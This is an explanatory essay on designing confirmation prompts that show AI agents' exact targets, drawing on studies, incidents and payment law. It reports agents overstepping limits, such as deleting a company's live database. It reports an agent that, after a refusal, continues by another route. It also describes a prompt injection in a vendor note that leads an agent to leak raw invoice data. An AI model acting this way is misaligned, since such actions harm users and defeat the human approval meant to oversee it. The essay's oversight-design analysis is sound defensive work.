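# Confirmation prompts that show the exact target of an AI agent's action

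## How an instruction becomes an action on one particular target

A confirmation prompt is a message that a program shows before it carries out an action, so that a person can allow or stop it. A familiar example is the "Are you sure?" box that appears before a computer deletes a file. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can use tools to do things like search a mailbox, send a message, change a customer record or run a command on a server. Many agents pause before riskier actions and ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse them.

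Some confirmation prompts offer only a yes/no choice about whether to go ahead. Others show the resolved target, which is the specific account, person, file or set of records the agent will act on. The approver then sees a full email address, an account number or a list of the records to be deleted. Some prompts also require the approver to retype the target. Designers include these steps because an agent can choose the right kind of action but apply it to the wrong target.

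### From the words to the effect

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Email the draft contract to Alex Rivera." The user's address book lists two people with that name. One is the client's lawyer, who is waiting for the draft, and the other is a former colleague who now works for a rival firm.

The agent can easily match the verb to an action, since it has a tool for sending email. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a typical specification of such a tool, `send_email`, which requires a subject, a message and a recipient given as an email address. "Alex Rivera" is only a display name, a label that several people may share. The mail system needs an identifier, a string that refers to exactly one thing. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) includes a record of an agent that didn't find the identifiers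 first. It passed two people's names to its email tool, got an "Invalid email address" error, looked the names up in the contacts and sent the message again.

The agent searches the contacts and must choose one address for "Alex Rivera". This link between the name and an address is the binding, and the instruction doesn't determine it. After its failed call, the agent in that record wrote itself a guideline for when several contacts match. It would take the best match by exact name, same city or most recent contact, log the choice, and ask the user if the match stayed ambiguous. These tests may not pick the right Rivera. Both match the name exactly and may well live in the same city, and the most recent contact could easily be the former colleague.

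The agent then issues the tool call with `alex.rivera@northgate.example` as the recipient. The call includes neither the name nor the other candidate. The address is valid, so the mail server delivers the contract to the rival firm.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, write an action as a triple ⟨t, B, x⟩, where t is the tool, B the set of bindings and x everything else, such as the wording of the message. An entity binding failure is an action with the right t and at least one wrong member of B. The contract email has two bindings, a person and a document. Their test covered 60 office tasks and five models. Under the four methods that made the agent act without asking, no run used the wrong tool, but 24 to 26% of runs hit the wrong target. The wrong-target rate was 20% when people or objects shared a name, and 90 to 100% when the right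 meeting depended on a date or on which event the user meant. Suresh Babu and Indukuri chose tasks with confusable targets and ruled out asking under these methods, so the rates don't represent everyday use, but they do show that the errors were in the bindings.

Some instructions refer to a group of targets, such as "Delete the inactive customers." The agent has to turn "inactive" into a condition that a database can test, for example no login in the past 90 days. The query returns 200 records, and the agent calls the delete tool on all of them. Five of those records belong to active customers who pay every month but never log in because their software connects automatically. Every ID in the call is real and no two customers share a name, so the error comes from how the agent defined "inactive."

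### Errors that a prompt might catch

The two examples contain most of the errors that a confirmation prompt could expose, though there are a few others.

- The wrong individual with the same name. This is the Rivera case, and it arises in customer service too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks from a retail benchmark. When the lookup tool returned only that other customer, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.
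- A near-identical identifier. The lawyer writes from `harlanlegal.example`, and the agent picks an old entry at `harlan-legal.example`. Server jobs and files invite the same confusion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account by the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, took the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been someone else's.
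- A set that is too wide, as with the 200 customers. Calendars produce a small version of it: *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists confusion between one occurrence of a meeting and the whole series among the predictable failures of agents.
- The wrong environment. Software companies usually keep a live system and a test copy side by side, often with matching names inside each.
- The right target with the wrong content. The lawyer gets the email, but the attachment is last month's draft, or a copy that still carries internal comments. A prompt that shows only the recipient's address cannot expose this.

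Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays a well-known case of the wrong-environment error, as told by Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent on a routine task in the test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the hosting provider, Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reproduces the request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It contains the operation name, `volumeDelete`, and a volume ID that begins `3d2c42fb`. Railway's system checked the credentials and ran the deletion at once, as it would have for any script. The company later recovered the data. An approver who saw only the volume ID could not have told whether the volume was live. This complicates the advice to "show the ID", because an identifier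 that is unique for a machine can still be meaningless to a person.

Choosing the wrong operation is a different error from choosing the wrong target. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks to *request* $30 and an agent that proposes a transfer out of the user's account. A yes/no prompt that names the operation already exposes this error, so showing the target adds less. In the PocketOS case, the word "delete" might likewise have been enough, because nobody had asked for a deletion.

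The wording of the instruction strongly affects how often these errors occur. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 software-operations tasks and wrote each instruction in 32 versions, from fully explicit to very vague, while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. Agents ran with confirmations switched off. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that touched a wrong object rose from 9.6% when the instruction named a unique target to 75.1% when it used phrases like "the old one". The share that did more than the task required rose from 31.4% to 87.0%, so this error was common even when the target was spelled out. Agents were almost as likely to act when the wording placed the operation on a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it placed it on a contained one (65.5%). The models tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4)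 are not the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

### The approver did not choose the target

Confirmation boxes are decades older than agents. Someone who deletes a file by hand has already opened the folder and clicked on the file, so the box only repeats a choice they made a second ago and guards against a misplaced click. When someone instructs an agent in words, the agent chooses the target. The confirmation prompt may be the first place the approver sees `alex.rivera@northgate.example`, and for an email it is also their last chance to stop the message.

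Even if an agent asks whenever it is in doubt, the prompt may still need to show the exact target, because search results can hide the ambiguity from the agent. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a request that fitted two records equally well and varied what the search tool returned. When the tool listed both records, 36 earlier models acted anyway in 20% of runs. When it showed one record and a count of two, they acted in 54%. The newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026 never acted under either condition. But when the tool returned only the first match, with no sign of a second, these newest models acted in 93 to 100% of runs, about as often as when only one record existed.

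This result has a proof. If everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, then no agent, however capable, can act less often when there are two, unless it first asks a question. In the retail test, where the lookup tool gave no sign of a second match, even the two newest models that Zhao and colleagues ran wrote to the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

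The same team had a model annotate the source code of 418 lookup tools. Outside benchmarks, about two in five of the tools that cap their results give no sign that more records exist. Nearly all of those caps are ten records or more, so a search that matches two Riveras would normally return both. The problem is therefore narrower than the retail test might suggest.

The approver may know that the lawyer works at Harlan Legal when the agent does not, even if the agent could not find that fact by searching. Showing the resolved target lets the approver check it against what they know. This works only if the prompt takes its text from the call that will run and the approver reads it. Approvers become less likely to read a prompt carefully after seeing it many times, an effect called habituation.

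Sometimes no prompt appears. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for explicit approval of every action that fell under a permission. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser. The Claude chatbot, with a tool set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. A draft does little harm, but the setting seemed to guarantee a prompt. Records in the browser showed that the system had marked the step as needing no approval.

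In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. One task was an email to a professor, which the agent sent without showing it to them first. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of that task. Their wish to approve the action beforehand averaged 4.65 on a five-point scale, against 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks. This is good evidence that a small, technical group wanted a confirmation step, but it doesn't show whether they would have spotted a wrong address.

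### Slips and mistaken intentions

A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended. For example, a user means to send a contract to their lawyer, but it goes to a rival. Or a list meant to contain only customers who have left includes five who have not. Showing the resolved target can help with slips because the approver knows the intended target and can compare the two.

Showing the exact target does not correct a mistaken intention, because the target is the one the user wanted. Suppose the client replaced the lawyer last week and nobody told the user. The agent resolves "Alex Rivera" to the lawyer's address, the prompt shows it in full, and the user recognises it and approves, but the email still goes to the wrong person. Or suppose the law requires the company to keep the records of former customers for some years. The user, who doesn't know this, looks through an accurate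 list of departed customers and deletes their records.

The distinction is a little less clear in practice. One student in Pochampally and colleagues' study had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought there should be a review first because they might have wanted to add or leave out something. A pause gives people time to change their minds. A prompt can also correct a user's mistake by showing facts beyond the target's identity. For example, a date of last payment beside each customer's name could correct a user's false belief that all 200 have left. A designer has to decide in advance which facts are worth the space.

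### Measuring whether a prompt works

A prompt does its job if the approver stops wrong actions and lets right ones through. These are separate achievements, so they need separate numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that the approver stops:

catch rate = wrong actions refused ÷ all wrong actions shown

A false refusal happens when the approver stops an action that was right, and its rate has the right actions as its base:

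false refusal rate = right actions refused ÷ all right actions shown

Either number is useless alone. An approver who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, and one who approves everything never makes a false refusal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, pair the two measures for this reason. With a conventional prompt, the participants in their study approved 66 of 120 requests that broke a restriction the user had set, and 110 of 120 legitimate ones. That is a catch rate of 45% and a false refusal rate of about 8%. (Their bad requests were breaches of a user's rules, and many had nothing visibly wrong with the target, so the 45% is not an estimate for wrong addresses.)

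The balance between wrong actions stopped and right actions refused depends on how rare wrong actions are. Half the requests in that study were bad. If an office agent made 1,000 requests, 10 of them wrong, and both of the study's rates carried over, the approver would stop four or five wrong actions and about 80 right ones. The real false refusal rate would probably be lower, since seeing so many bad requests gave people in the study reason to be suspicious. Still, the rarity of wrong actions explains why a screen that looks excellent in a laboratory can irritate people in an office.

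Anthropic's figures for an automatic classifier that stands in for the approver show the same trade-off. A fast first filter let through 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. When a slower second check reviewed the actions the filter flagged, the combined system let through 17% of the dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones. At these rates, for the same 1,000 requests, the filter alone would stop about nine of the 10 wrong actions but also block 84 right ones, while the full system would stop about eight and block four. Anthropic chose the full system, though someone might reasonably choose the filter alone for agents that delete databases.

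Errors are harder to count when one action affects many records. If the approver refuses to delete the 200 customers because five are active, the refusal also delays 195 correct deletions. Scoring each record separately would give 195 false refusals. The sensible convention is to count the whole call as one wrong action and the refusal as a catch, since the agent can run the call again without the five.

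## Why a yes/no prompt misses wrong targets

### Four steps to a catch

Suppose the agent has settled on the rival's address for "Alex Rivera" and a confirmation prompt appears. The approver stops the email only if four things happen in turn. The prompt shows the address, the approver reads it, the approver recognises that it belongs to the wrong Rivera, and the approver refuses. A failure at any step lets the contract go out, so the catch rate is a product:

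catch rate = P(shown) × P(read) × P(recognised) × P(refused)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. P(recognised), for example, is the chance that someone who has read a wrong address notices that it is wrong. The formula leaves out cases where the approver clicks "no" for a reason unrelated to the error.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company's email agent shows the full address in 90% of its prompts and cuts it short in the rest because the window is narrow. Approvers read the address 40% of the time. When they read a wrong one, they recognise it 70% of the time and then refuse 95% of the time. They therefore catch 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 24%, of wrong addresses. A wider window that always shows the full address would raise the catch rate to 27%, while persuading approvers to read twice as often would raise it to 48%. Because the rates are multiplied,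 the catch rate can't exceed 40% while approvers read only 40% of addresses, however much the other steps improve.

Adding detail to a prompt gives the approver more information but can make them less likely to read it. Many approvers won't read a prompt that lists a name, an account number and a last payment date for each of 200 customers. Recognizing a wrong target also depends on what the approver knows. Hossain and colleagues point out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, the five active customers look like the other 195 unless the list includes payments.

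The main designs work on different steps.

| Design | Step it mainly tries to raise |
|---|---|
| Building the prompt from the call that will run | Shown: the text on screen matches the real target |
| Full addresses and identifiers | Shown: the two Riveras no longer look alike |
| Preview of the affected records | Shown and recognised: a record that doesn't belong can stand out |
| Dry run | Shown: the approver sees a command's effects as well as its wording |
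| Readback | Read and recognised: the approver has to attend to the target as someone repeats it |
| Re-entry | Read: the approver can't continue without dealing with the target |
| Fewer prompts | Read: each prompt gets more attention |

None of these designs does much to help with the last step, refusing, perhaps because it looks easy. But clicking "no" stops only one call, and the agent may try another. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with a different approach and didn't know whether it was still within the limit. If the approver refuses an email to the rival and the agent then shares the contract with the same person through a link, the rival still gets the contract.

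### Prompts with nothing to check

"Send this email?" gives the approver no recipient to compare with the one they intended, so P(shown) is zero. "Send this email to Alex Rivera?" is no better when there are two Alex Riveras. Either question reads the same whether the agent has picked the lawyer or the rival, so if an approver relies on the prompt alone, their catch rate equals their false refusal rate. An approver who refuses 2% of correctly addressed emails will also stop 2% of the wrongly addressed ones.

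On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) sets out the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill at a shift change by playing a recorded message over the phone. A warning officer should have sent a test message but chose a live template from a drop-down menu that held both test and live ones. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes".

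The prompt had the same wording for test and live alerts and didn't show the officer the text of the message again. Staff used one interface and one login for both kinds of alert, whereas Wiley found that other agencies commonly keep the live system behind a separate login or in a separate application. Some other alert software marks its test screens with colours or watermarks. Hawaii's agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert systems.

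A better prompt might not have prevented this alert, because the officer may have meant to send it. In a written statement, the officer reported hearing the words "this is not a drill", which the recording did contain, but missing the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", and so believing the threat was real. If that is true, the error was a mistaken intention rather than a slip, and a prompt that said "LIVE ALERT TO THE WHOLE STATE" would only have confirmed the officer's choice. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said in January that the regulator could not fully judge the claim, but the FCC's final report in April accepted it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* quotes the finding that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real."

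The prompt could not have exposed a wrong template, but a clearer prompt probably would not have stopped the Hawaii alert. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, McGinnis (2018) recommended prompts that distinguish live messages from tests. But McGinnis said sign-off by a second officer would have prevented the alert, because the sender was the only person who thought the missile was real.

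In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and all three missed the same mistake. The bank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent nearly $900 million of the loan's principal. According to Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 opinion, in a federal court in New York, staff had to set three fields on a screen to an internal account to keep the principal inside the bank, and they set only one. One person entered the payment, another checked it and a third gave the final approval, and all of them believed that the single field was enough.

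At the end, the software showed the warning "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. This was true of the intended payment too, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The recipients were right and only the amount was wrong, but the warning didn't include the amount. A person who expected $7.8 million would very likely have stopped at a figure more than a hundred times larger.

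The two cases also show that a second approver helps when they have information the first one lacks. The Hawaiian officer's colleagues had heard the words that the officer missed, so any of them could have corrected the mistake. Citibank's three approvers shared one false belief about the software, and the warning gave them no new information. The bank then spent two years trying to recover about $500 million from lenders who kept the money. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022 (Hill, 2022, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*).

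Some AI agents use prompts with as little detail as Hawaii's. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval prompts and reports that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus, in its default setting, ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Most prompts in commercial use show the raw command on a single line, but a command can easily fail to show what it will act on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

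The same paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts 105 in which user review played a part. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. In 80, the user had switched approval off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. (A few reports are in both groups.) Since every report describes something that went wrong, the counts don't measure how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm.

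A prompt can also put the target behind a link such as "Show details", but few people will click it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When Chrome warned that it could not verify a site's identity, users clicked "Help me understand" 1.6% of the time. In Firefox, nobody in the data opened "Technical Details". An address behind such a link has a P(shown) close to zero.

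### Prompts that people do not read

Showing the target is necessary but may achieve little. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which tested how carefully people check commands when Claude Code asks them to approve each one, as it normally did. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

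The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, the "auto mode" of the title, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only six more. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

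The dangerous command was on the screen every time, so P(shown) was 1, and the remaining three steps had a combined probability of 0.136. If every tester who read the command had recognised the danger and refused, only about one in seven would have read it. A design that only adds the exact target to the prompt could fail in the same way.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for people doing their own work. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and some may have read the command and approved it anyway. Older experiments on browser warnings show how large the effect of a test setting can be. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through warnings, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, compared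 with 36% of those logging in with their own passwords.

Other features of the experiment would tend to raise the catch rate. People usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The planted command was also obviously dangerous, whereas `alex.rivera@northgate.example` looks ordinary. An approver who glances at a prompt might notice a command that wipes a disk but would probably miss a wrong address, so the catch rate for wrong targets could be even lower.

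The decline from 17% to 5% is a little less certain than it looks. Each tester saw one planted command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Anthropic does not say whether the timing was random. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since its post explains why it was replacing these prompts with its own classifier. The post gives no examples of the planted commands and no false refusal rate for either side of the comparison. Simon Willison, a software developer who often writes about agent security, accepted the main point in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. These doubts are unlikely to reverse a gap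 as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the size of the gap in ordinary use is unknown.

Anthropic reports that in real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post, and suggests that many of them click without looking. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because it doesn't measure whether users refuse the right requests. If one request in 100 is wrong, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests, and so would a careless one who refused one in 100 at random.

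Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of those plans. A rejected plan may contain no error, since the user may just prefer another approach. Still, the rejection rate suggests that people who accept almost every command do consider plans, which come less often and which they can judge against their own goals. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either turned on a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

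Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline among people who review code that AI agents write. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell.

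Yu and colleagues say they cannot rule out that approvals rose because the agents improved. Their stronger evidence against this is that approval followed the number of reviews a person had done much more closely than it followed the date, whereas improvements to the agents should have shown up with the date. They also argue that reviewers who had come to trust good code would approve more but inspect as closely as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. That argument is weak, because better code also leaves less to comment on. The study is decent evidence that experience makes reviewers more lenient, but it does not show that they miss more errors, because the data include no measure of code quality.

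### Habituation and rare errors

A person who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it may have learned to trust the agent or may have stopped paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust. So far, studies of older warnings have distinguished trust from inattention better than studies of agents have.

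*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment with permission warnings. In the field experiment, people's adherence to the warnings fell substantially. It fell much more slowly, and was still high at the end, in a group whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Trust in the software can't easily explain that difference, because the groups differed only in how the warnings looked. So part of the decline came from seeing the same box repeatedly.

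The habit also spreads from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. This can happen even when people can tell the two apart. Giving the two kinds of message a different look or a different way of responding reduced the effect. Being used to cookie banners and update notices may therefore make people less attentive to an agent's request to email a contract, even if it is the first such request they have seen.

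In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. This suggests that the look and wording of a prompt affect how people answer, but it is little evidence of whether they would spot a mistake in one.

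Warnings can still work. In Akhawe and Felt's data, users clicked through only 9 to 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, depending on the browser and the type of warning. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, users clicked through 70.2% of warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox. Chrome repeated this warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's exception, so Chrome's users may have grown more tired of it. Chrome also blocked some important sites without offering a choice, which Akhawe and Felt estimate could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Of the users who clicked through Chrome's warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Google later redesigned the warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

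One likely reason for the difference between the kinds of warning is how often they were right. Nearly every warning about a malicious site was true. Warnings about a site's identity often came from a harmless fault in the site's setup, so people had good reason to learn that clicking through was safe. The most common identity error in Chrome was also the one that users ignored most often, at 81.8%. (The warnings differed in wording and design as well, so frequency can't take all the credit.)

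Agent prompts are in a worse position than either, because most of them appear when nothing is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a prompt properly takes five seconds. If one action in 100 is wrong, the approver spends about eight minutes reading for each error they could find. If one in 1,000 is wrong, they spend 83 minutes, which would be far too long for catching a misdirected lunch invitation but worthwhile for preventing the deletion of a database. Skimming may be sensible for most prompts, but when all prompts look alike, the approver can't tell which ones to read properly.

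Across studies of agents, people also caught fewer errors when errors were rarer. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens in a study where half the requests were bad, and people caught 45% of the bad ones with the conventional screen. In Anthropic's test, each session contained only one bad command, and testers caught 13.6% of these commands. The tasks and the kinds of error also differed, so rarity explains at most part of the gap.

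The staff in Hawaii had often clicked "yes" during drills. According to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert*, the agency ran six missile drills eight days before the false alert. Its procedures had an officer end each drill by sending a test message, and the software asked the same question each time. The FCC concluded that the frequent drills had made a false alert more likely.

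## Building the prompt from the action that will run

Reading a prompt helps only if its text matches the action. If the prompt names the right lawyer but the email goes to someone else, even an approver who reads every word will leak the contract. In every design that shows the exact target, ordinary code, not the agent, must therefore generate the prompt's text from the call that will run. Where the prompt puts a name beside an identifier, the code looks the name up in the system of record, which is the database that an organisation treats as authoritative for that kind of fact, such as its address book or customer list.

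The code usually sits between the agent and its tools, and engineers often call it a gate. It receives each call the agent proposes, shows the prompt, and passes the call on only after the approver allows it.

### When the agent describes its own action

Suppose the agent asks in its own words, "Shall I send the draft contract to Alex Rivera, your lawyer at Harlan Legal?", but the call it has prepared goes to `alex.rivera@northgate.example`, the former colleague. This can happen without any deceit, because nothing ensures that the description and the address match. The model took the description from the conversation, where the user had mentioned a lawyer, and the address from a contact search, where it picked the wrong entry.

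The approver reads "your lawyer at Harlan Legal" and clicks "yes". The wrong address never appeared, so P(shown) is zero. This may be worse than asking "Send this email?", because the detail gives the approver a reason to think they have checked the recipient.

A gate that works from the call would show something like this:

```
Send email
To:          alex.rivera@northgate.example
Contact:     Alex Rivera, Northgate
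Attachment:  draft-contract.docx (saved today, 10:42)
```

The approver expected Harlan Legal and now has a chance to notice Northgate.

The lookup has to start from the address in the call. If the code searched the address book for "Alex Rivera" instead, it might find the lawyer first and print "Harlan Legal" on a prompt for an email to Northgate. If no contact has the address, the prompt should say so rather than show a name supplied by the agent. Address books also contain mistakes, so the prompt should show the address as well as the name.

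The agent's own explanation has some value because it can give a reason for the action, which the call does not contain. A prompt could print it below the facts and label it as the agent's. But a hurried approver may read the fluent explanation and skip the address. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by leaving the agent's explanation out of their design. A separate monitor records the agent's calls, and the screen shows the pending action beside the user's original restriction, word for word, so the approver can compare them.

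### From a proposed call to an approved one

The full procedure has six steps.

1. Freeze the arguments. The gate copies the tool's name and every argument, including any that the tool would otherwise fill in by default, such as an automatic copy to a manager. The agent can propose a new call but cannot edit this one.
2. Resolve names to identifiers. If the call contains "Alex" or "the latest draft", the gate replaces it with one address or one version of a file. If a name fits two records, the gate asks which one the user means.
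3. Render the prompt. A fixed template displays the frozen arguments, with names from the system of record beside them.
4. Record the approval against those exact arguments.
5. Check again immediately before running the call.
6. Ask afresh if anything has changed.

For the fourth step, the gate can store a hash. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a longer piece of data, and changing even one character of the data almost certainly produces a different string. The gate computes

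h = H(tool, arguments, approver, expiry time)

and stores h when the approver clicks "yes". Before the call runs, the gate computes the hash again from what is about to go out. If the recipient has changed from `harlanlegal.example` to `harlan-legal.example`, the two hashes differ and the gate stops the call. It also marks h as used, so that one approval cannot send the email twice.

The same call can list its arguments in different orders, so the code has to put them into one standard form before computing h, or it will ask for approval again when the call has not changed. An attachment needs a hash of its contents, because if h covers only the name `draft-contract.docx`, a colleague could save a new version under that name after the approval and the check would still pass.

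Groups of records raise a harder problem. The call to delete the inactive customers might contain the condition "no login for 90 days" or a list of 200 customer IDs. Suppose the approver allows the condition after lunch and the deletion runs that evening. Any customer who passes the 90-day mark in the afternoon will be deleted too, although the condition and its hash are the same as before. Freezing the list of IDs prevents this. It does not help a customer on the list who logs in that afternoon, since the ID stays the same. The gate has to look at the login dates again as well, because a matching hash shows only that the call is unchanged. (Some tools for managing servers deal with part of this by saving the approved plan in a file and running that file.)

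If the agent corrects a typo in the message after approval, a strict gate shows the approver another prompt. A looser gate could bind the approval to only the recipient and the attachment, but the agent could then add a paragraph that the approver never saw. For an email to someone outside the company, binding the approval to everything seems worth the occasional extra prompt, especially if the second prompt highlights what changed.

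Some errors remain even when the prompt exactly matches the call that will run. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The prompt shows the right tool, recipient and file name, but the approver can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file.

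### Signatures and payments

Cryptographers met the same problem with digital signatures. To sign a document digitally, a person's device uses a secret key to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. The device signs the file's raw data, but the person reads what a program displays from that data. If a contract contains a field that displays the current date, the signer could see one date and a judge could later see another, with a valid signature both times. Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have used the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the property that rules this out. The usual ways to get closer to it are to sign only simple formats with no changing parts, and to use a separate device that shows on its own screen what it is about to sign.

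In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page on which staff approved transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the staff's devices produced valid signatures for a different transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. An agent's confirmation gate has the same weakness if the agent can edit the program that displays the prompt, so the gate should run somewhere the agent cannot change.

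European payment law has a similar rule, called dynamic linking. When a customer pays online, the bank must normally ask for two kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint, which together produce an authentication code. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires that the payer be "made aware of the amount of the payment transaction and of the payee". The code must be specific to that amount and payee, and "any change to the amount or the payee results in the invalidation" of the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

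The amount and the payee correspond to the frozen arguments, and the code corresponds to the stored approval. The article also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of "the information displayed to the payer", which makes it stricter than a rule that only tied the code to the transaction.

Unlike a hash of the whole call, the rule covers only the amount and the payee, not the payment date or the message to the recipient. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. On a literal reading, a code for €100 to one supplier and €900 to another would also fit €900 to the first and €100 to the second. An agent's gate can easily avoid this by hashing each payee together with its own amount. Article 5 also does not specify whether the payer must see an account number or only a name, so two payees called Alex Rivera could look the same.

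Banks may skip the whole procedure for a payment to someone on a list of trusted payees that the customer has approved. They may also skip it for a payment of up to €30, as long as the customer has spent no more than €100, or made no more than five such payments, since the last full check. If an agent picks the wrong one of two trusted payees, the customer may never see a prompt.

The law firm Osborne Clarke advises that payments started by AI agents in the EU fall under these same rules. It expects disputes to be about whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. That is a good reason for a gate to store the text it displayed along with the hash. The EU is also replacing the wider payment law. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October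 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still has to vote, so the new text is not yet law.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, extends the idea from a payment to a purchase. In that first version, the merchant signs a cart that lists the items and the price, and the user then signs the same cart on their own device. If the agent or the merchant swaps an item afterwards, the signatures no longer match the cart. For purchases while the user is away, the user instead signs a description in advance, such as two concert tickets below a certain price. Because the agent chooses the tickets after the user signs, it might buy tickets for the right band in the wrong city, and the purchase could still fit everything the user signed.

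### What agent products and protocols show

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which the program that runs the agent is the client and the program that offers the tools is the server. In the version dated 28 July 2026, the protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and "show tool inputs to the user before calling the server". The stated purpose is to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. Each client decides how to design the prompt, and neither recommendation ties an approval to the inputs that the client displayed.

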